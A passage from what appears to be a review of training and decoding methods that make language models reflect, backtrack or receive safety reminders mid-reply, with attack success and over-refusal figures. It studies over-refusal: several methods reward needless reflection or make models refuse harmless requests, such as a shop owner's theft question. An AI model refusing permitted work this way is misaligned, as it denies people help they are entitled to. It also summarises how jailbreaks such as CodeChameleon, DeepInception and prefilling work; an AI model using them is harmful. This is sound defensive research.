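|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once, without a marker | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Starts to help, reflects, then refuses | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Starts to help, reflects, then helps anyway | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Helps, without a marker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model therefore receives a higher reward for going wrong and recovering than for refusing at once. It also receives the same bonus when nothing has gone wrong. If a shop owner asks about blind spots and the model answers well, it receives 1.0 without a reflection and 1.3 with a needless one. Kumar and colleagues' bonus would be zero in that case.

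Comparing replies within each group can make this incentive stronger. Suppose that all eight replies to a harmless request are harmless and four contain a reflection marker. The safety scores are identical, so they provide no learning signal. Ma and colleagues standardise each part of the reward separately, which gives the replies with a marker a reflection score of +1 and the others −1, and then multiply these scores by a weight of 0.3. Before a final rescaling across the batch, the replies with a marker score +0.3 and those without score −0.3, so this request trains the model only to produce the marker.

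The training data fit this reading. The researchers used 1,500 DRA examples and 500 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, and they added reflection markers to the replies to both, so the model learned from the start to reflect on harmless text. In published examples, the trained model reflects on school mathematics problems about stickers and the price of a coat, checking its arithmetic. The researchers credit this habit for a rise from 84.50% to 90.15% on GSM8K. They would regard such a reflection as useful, even though there was no harm to find.

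The safety judge also counts refusals as harmless, which is a more serious problem. Under the published formula, a reflection followed by a needless refusal receives 1.3, while a direct and helpful answer receives 1.0. Mathematics questions have some protection because the judge checks whether the answer is correct, but the formula has no similar check for a question such as the shop owner's. The judge already has instructions to label the text before the marker as safe or unsafe, and to record whether each part is a refusal. Ma and colleagues could have used those labels to give the bonus only when the first part was unsafe.

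### REFLECTOR's results

The main safety measure is the defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that do not get a harmful answer. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, has its own "goodness" score, for which higher is also better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA attack | 10.04% | 88.16% | 92.31% |
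| DrAttack, another indirect attack | 29.80% | 89.88% | 95.49% |
| Toxic requests from WildChat | 38.50% | 72.40% | 81.20% |
| StrongREJECT goodness score | 40.54% | 65.78% | 89.31% |
| Tokens per StrongREJECT reply | 296 | 392 | 303 |

Training the model to copy examples produced nearly all of the improvement against DRA. Rewards added much more on openly harmful requests, which the fine-tuning data did not include. The case for rewards is therefore stronger for unfamiliar requests than for attacks that resemble the examples. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without the first stage, with a prompt specifying the format. Defence against DRA reached 87.88%, but accuracy on AdvGLUE, a language test with deliberately altered text, fell from 58.33% to 54.20%.

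Models trained on examples from three other indirect attacks, without seeing DRA, still resisted DRA 91–92% of the time. In a multi-turn attack that gradually shifts the topic, the defence success rate rose from 21% to 91%. When the attacker put 16 harmful demonstrations before the request, the original model always complied, while the trained one resisted 72% of the time. Defence against DRA fell by less than two percentage points when the researchers blocked the reflect token during decoding.

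Raising the bonus, λ, from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 45.20% to 42.15%, and on AdvGLUE from 68.29% to 60.03%. It did not improve results on any of the three safety tests in this comparison. Ma and colleagues think that a large bonus lets risky requests dominate the training. More frequent reflection on harmless text could also explain the decline, but they measured the marker's frequency only on harmful requests, where it appeared in 85–100% of successful defences.

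The evidence that the bonus is needed at all is weaker. With λ = 0, defence against DRA was 83.65%, lower than after fine-tuning alone. But three of the five scores for that setting match the fine-tuned model's to the second decimal, which would be a strange coincidence if the model had been trained further.

The best ratio of safety examples to general ones was 3:1, and a larger share of safety data reduced MMLU scores. The reset-token study settled on a far smaller share, one tenth. It measured helpfulness on open-ended conversations, whereas REFLECTOR's general tests have short answers that a program can check, which may explain part of the difference.

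Reinforcement learning removed most of the length that fine-tuning had added. Replies to StrongREJECT prompts were 33% longer than the original model's after fine-tuning, but only 2% longer after reinforcement learning. This comparison probably understates how much length reflection adds, since the original model often complied at length where the final model refuses. On GSM8K, where both models attempt the same problems, the average reply grew from 228 tokens to 237, or about 4%.

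REFLECTOR also scored 100% on XSTest, which most other studies use to measure over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person. Ma and colleagues used 200 prompts and counted any harmless response as a success, so they almost certainly tested only the unsafe prompts. A model that refused everything would also have scored 100%. None of their other tests measured false refusals, so it is unknown whether the incentive to reflect and refuse affected how the model responds to harmless requests.

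### Rewriting only the faulty passage

REFLECTOR's examples usually end in a refusal. *Backtracking for Safety* (*BSAFE*; Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to edit only the bad part of a reply. The model writes a backtrack token, copies out the faulty passage, writes a replace token and a safe version, and then continues the answer.

Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so a provider can adjust one kind of correction by changing the score of its backtrack token, without affecting the others. A medical researcher could, for example, switch off a rule against medical information and keep the check for toxic language. This control is useful because people disagree about minor violations. In one example from the prompt for generating training data, the answer to a question about good leaders is "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They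 are". Some users would welcome that edit, and others would consider it a false alarm.

The researchers tested BSAFE on 100 answers that start helpfully and then turn toxic, with the attacker supplying the text up to that point, a technique called prefilling. An ordinary Gemma 2 9B model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a version trained to reset in 45%, and the BSAFE version in 9%. The researchers designed this test around the kind of violation that BSAFE learns to edit, so it shows the method at its best. On HEx-PHI, an existing set of 300 harmful requests, prefilling succeeded 61.0% of the time against the ordinary model and 5.7% against BSAFE.

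The backtrack tokens can also protect a model when it is fine-tuned on someone else's data, but only if the provider runs the fine-tuning. At each position in the new training text, the provider checks how likely the BSAFE model is to backtrack. Where that probability exceeds 1%, training preserves the model's existing predictions for the backtrack tokens instead of teaching it the new text. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, prefilling succeeded on 7.7% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 80.3% for a method that protects only the first few tokens of a reply.

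### Adding a penalty for needless backtracking

BSAFE learned entirely from copied examples, and Sel and colleagues, who developed it, later found that this training had made its everyday answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that a stronger model preferred BSAFE's answers to those of an ordinary model in only 28.2% of comparisons. BSAFE's scores on two mathematics tests had hardly changed, so such tests can miss a large drop in the quality of everyday answers.

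They therefore reversed the way they made the data. They started with a good answer from the model they intended to train and inserted a harmful passage where it fit the context. The original answer supplied the correct continuation, and the length of the inserted passage determined how many tokens to delete. Trained on these examples, the model won 49.4% of comparisons. In the new format, the model also no longer has to copy out the faulty passage, which saved about 73 tokens per corrected reply, or roughly three seconds on a hosted model.

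The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses a language model as a critic. The critic looks for violations and checks whether the passage the model deleted contained one.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no backtracking | +1.0 |
| Violation without backtracking | −1.0 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1.0 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

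A needless interruption now earns 1.5 points less than carrying on. Suppose that a passage is a violation with probability q and that every correction succeeds. Backtracking then earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − q) − q, so backtracking is better only when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Under REFLECTOR's reward, a reflection that ends in a harmless reply earns points even when q is zero. The new reward also gives no extra credit for making a mistake and fixing it. But a needless refusal still earns the full +1, because it contains no violation.

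These results come from harmful requests in LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and from versions of the test in which an attacker inserts harmful text midway through the reply. The ranges cover five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

| Training | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, text inserted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Rewards without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
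| New backtracking examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Examples and rewards | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Copying examples was enough to handle the inserted text, which closely resembles the training data. Rewards produced the improvement on plain requests, where the model has to notice its own violation. The same pattern appears in REFLECTOR, and it is good evidence that a model needs practice on its own errors. Rewards without backtracking achieved little.

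The model also relied on its markers to resist attacks. When the researchers prevented it from producing any backtracking tokens, attack success on plain requests rose from 1% to 18%. Blocking them only in the middle of replies raised it to 7%. The quality of the critic mattered less. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made test cases, and replacing it with one that was 82% accurate raised attack success to only 2–4%.

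The trained models scored within 0.3 points of the original models on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Sel and colleagues did not report how often the trained models backtracked needlessly or refused harmless requests, so the effect of the −0.5 penalty is unknown.

### Practising on the model's own unsafe reasoning

*Self-ReSET* applies rewards to the thinking trace and uses no special tokens. The model learns to change course in ordinary words, for example by noting that a request looks like a trick question. During training, a guard model labels the trace token by token. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the program cuts the trace at the first of them and stores the beginning. The model later has to continue from that point and reach an acceptable answer. The store holds only the 256 most recent cases, so the practice material changes as the model's failures change.

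The reward is 1 if the model responds safely to a harmful request or answers a harmless one safely without refusing, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the other two rewards, this one treats a needless refusal as a failure. The researchers used 1,500 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones.

The closest alternative is RECAP, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. It also makes the model continue from bad reasoning, but another model writes that reasoning in advance. The supplied reasoning leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the model is also trained to recover from false alarms. A Llama-based reasoning model scored 91.87% for helpfulness on XSTest's harmless questions after this training, compared with 78.00% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests.

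Peng and colleagues found that too much practice in recovery does harm. They got the best results when they supplied flawed reasoning for half of the requests. When they supplied it for every harmful request, the model did not learn to start reasoning safely by itself, and safety declined. Supplying it for a larger share of requests also made the model less helpful on harmless ones.

*Self-ReSET* compares the two approaches directly, using its own reconstruction of RECAP. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and the XSTest score here is the share of harmless questions the model answers.

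| Model and test | Original | Ordinary rewards | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak defence | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B, XSTest answers | 91.2% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak defence | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest answers | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Safety improved a great deal, and over-refusal barely changed. The first model answered more harmless questions than before, and the second slightly fewer. This is the best evidence among these methods that a model can learn to catch its own errors without refusing more, but XSTest's questions are single sentences, much simpler than many real requests.

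The researchers conclude that reasoning written by another model is of little use to stronger models, since RECAP did no better than ordinary rewards on Qwen3-8B. In Peng and colleagues' own results, however, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 90.65% on WildJailbreak defence with RECAP and 80.72% with ordinary rewards. The two groups used different training data, so it is plausible but not settled that models benefit more from practising on their own errors.

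The method also depends on the guard model that finds those errors. In a test on 2,935 partial traces, with GPT-4o's judgments as the reference, the guard missed about a third of the unsafe traces. The published counts imply that it also flagged roughly 30% of the safe ones, of which there were only about 340. Because there were so few safe traces, 94.2% of the guard's "unsafe" labels were still correct, and the researchers conclude from this that it rarely raises false alarms. These mistakes would be far more disruptive if the guard interrupted users directly. During training they probably do limited damage, because the reward depends on the final answer, and a wrongly flagged trace on a harmless request still has to end in a helpful reply.

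The trained models recovered less often as the unsafe reasoning grew longer. Qwen-7B recovered 74.8% of the time after the first 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, but 39.7% of the time after a complete unsafe trace. Qwen3-8B fell only from 87.7% to 81.1%, while its untrained version never exceeded 7.5%. H-CoT, an attack that makes a harmful request seem less serious through a series of harmless-looking steps, was a harder test. Against it, the two DeepSeek-distilled models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time after training.

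## The case for inserting reflection from outside, without training

Training a model to interrupt itself takes data, computing time and access to the model's weights, and a developer has to repeat the work for every new model. Some researchers argue that much of this is unnecessary because existing models can already distinguish harmful text from harmless text when prompted, but rarely do so unprompted in the middle of an answer. The program that runs decoding can insert the prompt at that point.

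Inserting reflection from outside works on any open-weight model, including one with no safety training. A provider can check more often in a chatbot for children than in a tool for security researchers, and can switch the checks off without changing the model. Nobody has to collect examples of harmful replies. Later fine-tuning cannot remove the checks, because the program running the model controls when they happen, but it could still impair the model's judgement. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that program.

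The main design decision is when to interrupt. Checking after every token would be slow, and checking too rarely lets harmful text through.

### A question every 32 tokens

A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger. Li and colleagues taught a model to follow one during pretraining, whereas Phan and colleagues impose one on finished models. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, works as follows:

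1. The model writes 32 tokens.
2. The program inserts "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", then the text so far, then the start of a verdict.
3. The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
4. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the program removes the question and the model continues. Otherwise the program returns to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model generates again from there.

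Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.28 and "harmless" 0.12, with the rest spread over other words. The harmful share is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.70, which is above one half, so the program goes back.

The best evidence that models can make this judgement is how that share was distributed across datasets. It clustered near zero for maths problems and chat summaries. Two safety-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separated harmful from harmless text sharply. The base Llama model, which had not gone through the same safety training, also separated them fairly well.

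The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For HEx-PHI, the attacker prefills a harmful opening. DeepInception hides the request in nested layers of role-play, and the language-game attack hides it in a word game.

| Attack | No checks | One check | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.47 | 11.11 | 5.86 |
| AutoDAN | 72.88 | 4.04 | 0.00 |
| GCG | 73.86 | 33.80 | 15.77 |
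| DeepInception | 86.60 | 67.60 | 29.10 |
| Language games | 88.62 | 85.20 | 46.22 |
| CodeChameleon | 96.44 | 92.31 | 60.52 |

A single check after 32 tokens produced most of the improvement on HEx-PHI and AutoDAN. Repeated checks mattered much more for disguised requests, where the first 32 tokens may contain nothing objectionable.

CodeChameleon was the hardest case. It encrypts the request inside a programming task and supplies the function that decodes it. Phan and colleagues explain the weak result by saying that their method can catch only what the model itself recognises as harmful. The model answered the encrypted requests but often judged its own answers harmless. This is a problem for the argument, made earlier for the red flag token, that a model able to answer an encoded request must be able to understand it.

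A comparison on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggests that outside classifiers and self-checks catch different attacks. PromptGuard, a small classifier that reads only the request, stopped every CodeChameleon attack, while self-checks continued to the end of generation left 31.47% successful. On HEx-PHI, PromptGuard barely changed the attack success rate (34.55%, compared with 34.85% without it), while self-checks cut it to 7.88%. The comparison didn't test the classifiers on harmless tasks, so PromptGuard may have stopped CodeChameleon by blocking anything that looked like a coding puzzle.

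What happened after a harmful verdict is less clear. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A model that returns to the same checkpoint and decodes greedily will write the same text again, so something else must have changed. The paper describes letting the program substitute a safe fallback, and also ending the reply as soon as a check finds harm. The results are therefore good evidence that models can detect harm in their own text, but weak evidence that going back leads to a better answer.

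The checks changed scores on harmless tasks very little. When the checks continued to the end of the response, Llama's accuracy was 80.69% on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 79.82% without checks, and 61.19% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 60.80%. Scores on graduate-level science questions and chat summaries also stayed almost the same. But few of these tasks resemble harmful requests, and Phan and colleagues did not use XSTest or a similar test. They acknowledge that choosing between two words may misclassify borderline text.

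### How many checks a reply needs

The researchers chose the 32-token interval based on early experiments and later tested intervals of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens. They measured attack success on HEx-PHI and running time on 100 chat summaries. Checking every 16 tokens gave the best balance between the two. They suggest that long gaps let harmful passages through, while very short ones take too much time.

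They also trained a small network to set the number of checks for each reply, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The network takes as input the language model's internal representation of the request and the first few tokens of the answer. It is trained with squared-error loss to predict the smallest number of checks that exposed harm in a simulated run, or zero for a harmless request.

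With this predictor, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 8% of the time and the harmless test took 4,000 seconds, compared with 10% and 4,822 seconds for one fixed check per reply. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor brought attack success below 3% in 2,752 seconds, while two fixed checks took nearly 4,220 seconds to reach the same level.

The attack success rates come from harmful requests with ten prefilled tokens, and the times come from summarising harmless chats. The predictor was trained on neither dataset, but the two are easy to tell apart. A harmless question about preventing theft would be a harder test, and a wrong prediction there would add checks and more chances of a false alarm. A disguised attack could cause the opposite error, where the predictor outputs zero and no check takes place.

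### Five words at the start of the thinking trace

A check after 32 tokens comes too late to influence how a reasoning model first approaches a request. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) intervenes before the reasoning begins, by placing the words "Let's think about safety first" directly after the tag that opens the thinking trace. The model then continues from there. The phrase gives no verdict and does not tell the model to refuse. The main method fine-tunes a model to write this phrase, but the researchers also tested inserting it without any training.

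They tried the inserted phrase on five DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models. Each cell below gives the result without the phrase, then with it. Lower scores are better on StrongREJECT and on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. The last column is the average accuracy on three maths and science tests.

| Model size (billion parameters) | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
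| 1.5 | 51.9 → 34.6 | 58.1 → 43.1 | 52.24 → 49.49 |
| 7 | 49.2 → 14.8 | 41.4 → 22.1 | 65.34 → 64.70 |
| 8 | 37.3 → 9.8 | 36.2 → 20.7 | 62.73 → 62.15 |
| 14 | 31.7 → 8.3 | 34.0 → 18.2 | 75.64 → 76.08 |
| 32 | 19.8 → 7.3 | 32.0 → 16.2 | 74.90 → 74.06 |

The smallest model benefited least. Its StrongREJECT score fell by a third, while the other models' scores fell by 63% to 74%. This fits the view that the phrase draws on an ability the model already has, and that a very small model has less of it.

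Average reasoning accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on some benchmarks changed more. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.6% on MATH-500 and rose from 44.4% to 52.5% on graduate-level science questions. These scores provide little evidence about over-refusal.

Closing the thinking trace immediately, so that the model answers without reasoning, was even safer than inserting the phrase, but it made the largest model much worse at mathematics. That model's average harmfulness score was 3.00 with the trace closed and 11.75 with the phrase. It solved 30% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with the trace closed, 60% with the phrase and 63% with neither intervention.

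The reminder's position mattered a great deal. When Jeung and colleagues put a similar reminder at the end of the thinking trace instead, StrongREJECT scores were 30.4 points worse for the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points worse for the 8-billion-parameter one. That left the 7-billion-parameter model at about 45, close to its original 49.2. Apparently, the answer was already fixed by the end of the reasoning, and one sentence could not change it.

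Inserting the phrase at the start puts it in every reply, including harmless ones. The fine-tuned model is more selective. It wrote the phrase an average of 0.22 times per maths problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times under the PAIR attack, although training had shown the phrase only at the start of a trace. Fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's StrongREJECT score to 0.0, compared with 9.8 for insertion. The training took 1.5 minutes because the model had to learn only eight tokens, so in this case avoiding it saves very little time for anyone who has the weights.

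### A reminder when the model is confident

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, insert a reminder later in the thinking trace, and only under a certain condition. Their method, SafeRemind, relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = − Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Each time the model ends a line of its thinking trace, the program calculates the entropy for the next token. If the entropy is below 0.5, the program inserts the reminder. The threshold never changes, and each trace receives at most one reminder.

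Suppose that only three tokens are possible after a line break. With natural logarithms, the rule works out as follows:

| Probabilities of the three tokens | Entropy | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39 | Insert the reminder |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.18 + 0.46 = 0.64 | Continue |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.37 + 0.72 = 1.09 | Continue |

The program therefore interrupts the model when it is confident and not when it is uncertain. Kim and colleagues based this choice on 87 thinking traces that a DeepSeek-distilled model wrote in response to harmful requests. The model questioned the request in 69 of 456 paragraphs in traces that led to safe answers, compared with 23 of 523 in traces that led to unsafe ones. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before these questioning paragraphs and 1.47 before others. The researchers interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed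 to a line of reasoning, which is when they think a prompt to reconsider is most useful.

This is thin support for the rule. The average entropy of 1.30 is far above the threshold of 0.5, so the program acts when the model is much more confident than it usually was before questioning a request. A simpler explanation for the difference is that questioning paragraphs often begin with a stock word such as "Wait". A predictable first word lowers the entropy before it, whether or not the model has committed to anything.

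Harmless text can also have low entropy, as the researchers acknowledge, since a routine step in a calculation can be just as predictable. The reminder therefore has to prompt the model to judge the request itself. It contains a question about whether the request is potentially harmful, a list of 14 categories that include non-violent crimes and overly specialised advice, and an instruction not to respond if the request involves any of them. A question about preventing shoplifting involves a non-violent crime, so a model that followed the reminder literally would refuse the shop owner.

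The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show both effects. JailbreakBench is a set of 100 harmful requests, and the refusals are to XSTest's harmless questions.

| Reminder in the thinking trace | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Refusals, XSTest | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| When entropy is below 0.5 | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

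The entropy rule avoided many of the needless refusals and most of the loss in mathematics that constant reminders caused, but it let more harmful answers through. Any rule that inserts fewer reminders might produce a similar trade-off. Inserting the same number of reminders at random points would show whether entropy helps choose when to insert them.

Even with the entropy rule, refusals of harmless questions rose from 11 to 48 out of 250. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) also found this side effect in most cases when they re-tested SafeRemind, SafePath's inserted phrase and Progressive Self-Reflection. One of the questions SafeRemind tended to avoid was what kind of drug crack is. The counts of 11 and 48 are uncertain because Kim and colleagues counted any answer containing a listed word or phrase as a refusal. The list includes "illegal", which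 could easily appear in a helpful answer about drugs.

The safety scores may also overstate the method's benefit. The 14 categories in the reminder closely follow those of Llama Guard 3, the guard model that judged the answers, so the reminder in effect gave the model the grading criteria. Still, the gains were large and held up under attack. The share of safe answers rose from 44% to 88% under AutoDAN and from 62% to 97% under DeepInception. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, improved from 78.5% to 98.5% on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

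Providers can adjust the balance between safety and refusals. Allowing up to four reminders raised safe answers on JailbreakBench to 97%, but it also raised refusals on XSTest to 24.4%. A higher entropy threshold improved safety slightly and increased refusals to 27.2%.

### A guard model and a hidden buffer

A guard model gives a more direct signal of harm than entropy. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model with a buffer of text that the user cannot yet see. In the main experiments, the buffer holds 40 tokens, and the guard checks the request and the whole reply so far after every 20 new tokens. Because its input includes the request, the guard can in principle distinguish the shop owner from the thief.

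If the guard flags the text as harmful, the program deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier. It gives the model the request and the reply, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts this criticism at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from there. If the guard flags the new text too, the program tries again, up to five times. After that it lets the text through, so a harmful answer can still reach the user. The researchers suggest a fixed refusal as a better last resort.

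The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails. With no intervention, 12.28% of the replies were harmful. The table compares four ways of refilling the buffer after the guard raises an alarm. Quality is how often GPT-4o preferred the reply to one of its own, and waiting is the average number of tokens the user had to wait.

| Refilling the buffer | Harmful replies | Quality | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
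| Generate again without guidance | 10.06% | 58.34% | 66.15 |
| Favour tokens that the guard scores as safe | 6.59% | 56.20% | 61.06 |
| Subtract the predictions of an unsafe model | 4.57% | 49.63% | 57.71 |
| Write a self-criticism first | 4.53% | 55.95% | 57.06 |

Regenerating from the same point helped little, because the model often continued in the same way. The self-criticism cut the rate by more than half compared with an unguided retry and slightly reduced quality. This is better evidence for reflection than the results of Progressive Self-Reflection, because every row used the same guard and rollback and differed only in the text or probabilities that followed.

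When the researchers subtracted the unsafe model's predictions at every token instead of only after an alarm, 6.55% of replies were still harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero.

The harmful-reply rates are probably too low, because the same classifier served as the guard and the final judge. The program kept rewriting until that classifier approved, so any harm it missed counted as safe. The classifier also has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it supervised. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the added computation and suggest smaller guards. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it stops checking after the first alarm and intervenes for the rest of the reply. Using the unsafe model's predictions at full strength, this version reduced harmful replies to 3.54%, but quality also fell, to 45.41%.

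Lengthening the buffer reduced harmful replies more than allowing more attempts did. With a single attempt, a longer buffer brought harmful replies down to about 1%, with a wait of roughly 120 tokens. With a 20-token buffer, the rate levelled off at about 4.5%, however many attempts the program made. A short buffer may not reach back to where the answer went wrong, in which case every retry starts from a passage that already leads towards harm.

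False alarms would be a problem in this design. The instruction for the self-criticism describes the user's request as harmful, which makes it hard for the model to correct the guard's mistake. The criticism then becomes part of the reply, so the shop owner might see an apology in the middle of ordinary advice. The quality score is an average over all requests, so it cannot show how often this happened.

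### Disagreement with a small safety model

The last of these triggers builds up over several tokens. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) run a small safety-trained model, the expert, alongside the main one. The "neuron" is a running total of how far the two models' predictions differ. The program keeps this total outside both models and calculates it with a formula borrowed from models of biological neurons.

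At each step, the program measures the disagreement d between the main model's probabilities p and the expert's probabilities q, and adds it to a total V that slowly fades:

d = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, summed over every token v

V ← (1 − 1/τ) V + d

The disagreement d is 0 when the two models agree completely and 1 when they favour entirely different tokens. The constant τ sets how slowly V fades. When V reaches a threshold, the program corrects the next token and resets V.

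With τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, if d is 0.6 for three tokens in a row, V goes from 0.60 to 0.90 to 1.05, and the program intervenes at the third token. If d is 0.6 for one token and 0.1 for the next two, V goes from 0.60 to 0.40 to 0.30, and the program doesn't intervene. A brief difference in wording is therefore less likely to cause an intervention than a lasting one.

The correction moves the main model's probabilities towards the expert's:

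new p = p + α (q − p)

This is where self-reflection comes in. Before writing anything, the main model scores the request from 0 to 10 for severity, S, and for how actionable, evasive and targeted it is. The program takes the two highest of those last three scores, P₁ and P₂, and calculates a risk score:

r = max( S, ½ S + ½ × (P₁ + P₂)/2 )

If r is above 5, α is 0.9 for the whole reply. Otherwise, it is 0.1. Suppose the model gives the shop owner's question a severity of 3, and the question's two highest other scores are 6 and 4. Then r = max(3, 1.5 + 2.5) = 4, so α is 0.1 and any correction will be weak. A severity of 6 would raise α to 0.9 and make any correction nine times as strong. The program inserts no marker or reflection into the reply, so the user sees only a change in what the model writes.

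This method requires training only the expert, a model of about one billion parameters. Shen and colleagues train it with Qi and colleagues' method, which teaches a model to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful response. One expert can then serve larger models from the same family if they share its vocabulary.

The first two results columns in the table are attack success rates. XSTest errors include mistakes on both harmful and harmless questions. FalseReject contains only harmless requests that look harmful, and a higher score means the model answered more of them.

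| Model | Prefilling, 40 tokens | PAIR | XSTest errors | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 67.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 6% | 14.0% → 18.2% | 79.2% → 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.4% → 3.6% | 10% → 2% | 15.6% → 21.8% | 22.0% → 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 2.1% | 26% → 8% | 13.6% → 15.8% | 60.0% → 45.1% |

Self-reflection seems to contribute little to the protection. When the researchers removed it and fixed α at 0.75, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN succeeded against Vicuna 0–8% of the time across three thresholds, compared with 2–6% for the full method. The expert and the running total were enough to stop most attacks. The risk score is more useful for keeping the correction weak on harmless requests. This worked reasonably well in mathematics, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.8% for Llama and did not fall for Qwen3.

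With Shen and colleagues' method, all three models answered fewer of the requests in FalseReject, which are harmless but look harmful, although the paper says the method reduces unsafe output without increasing false rejection. Qwen3 gained some protection against PAIR and almost none against prefilling, which it already resisted, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by about 15 percentage points.

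## The case that reflection mostly makes models refuse more

Inserted reflection often makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Sceptics argue that it mainly makes the model more cautious, without improving its judgement. Ri and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that a reasoning model usually leans firmly towards refusing or complying before it starts its thinking trace, and that the trace seldom changes the outcome. If so, the model does little of its judging in the trace, and a reminder inserted there mostly pushes it towards refusal.

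### How the study counted refusals

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised as innocent, and 2,885 harmless ones from collections designed to provoke needless refusals.

The test requests were deliberately hard, because easy ones left little room to compare methods. Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but 85.7% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the harmless questions in XSTest but 58.1% of those in the harder OR-Bench. Both kinds of error would probably be much rarer in everyday use.

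Four guard models classified each final answer as a refusal or not. The attack success and over-refusal rates average their classifications. Where the researchers needed a single yes-or-no label, they counted an answer as a refusal only if at least three guards labeled it one, so a tie counted as compliance.

This method counts refusals without checking whether answers are harmful. If a model turned a disguised request for a scam into a harmless story, that would still count as a successful attack. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, instead judged whether answers contained harmful content. They recorded an attack success rate of 38.8% for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, less than half of Ri and colleagues' figure. The two groups used different samples, which may explain part of the gap. But counting only refusals misses any case where reflection makes an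 answer safe without a refusal.

### Predicting the outcome before any thinking

At each token, a model computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the representation at the first token of the thinking trace. At that point the model has read the whole request but written almost nothing.

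The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model went on to refuse than to one it went on to answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring harmful and harmless requests separately matters because a probe could do well on a mixture just by telling the two kinds apart.

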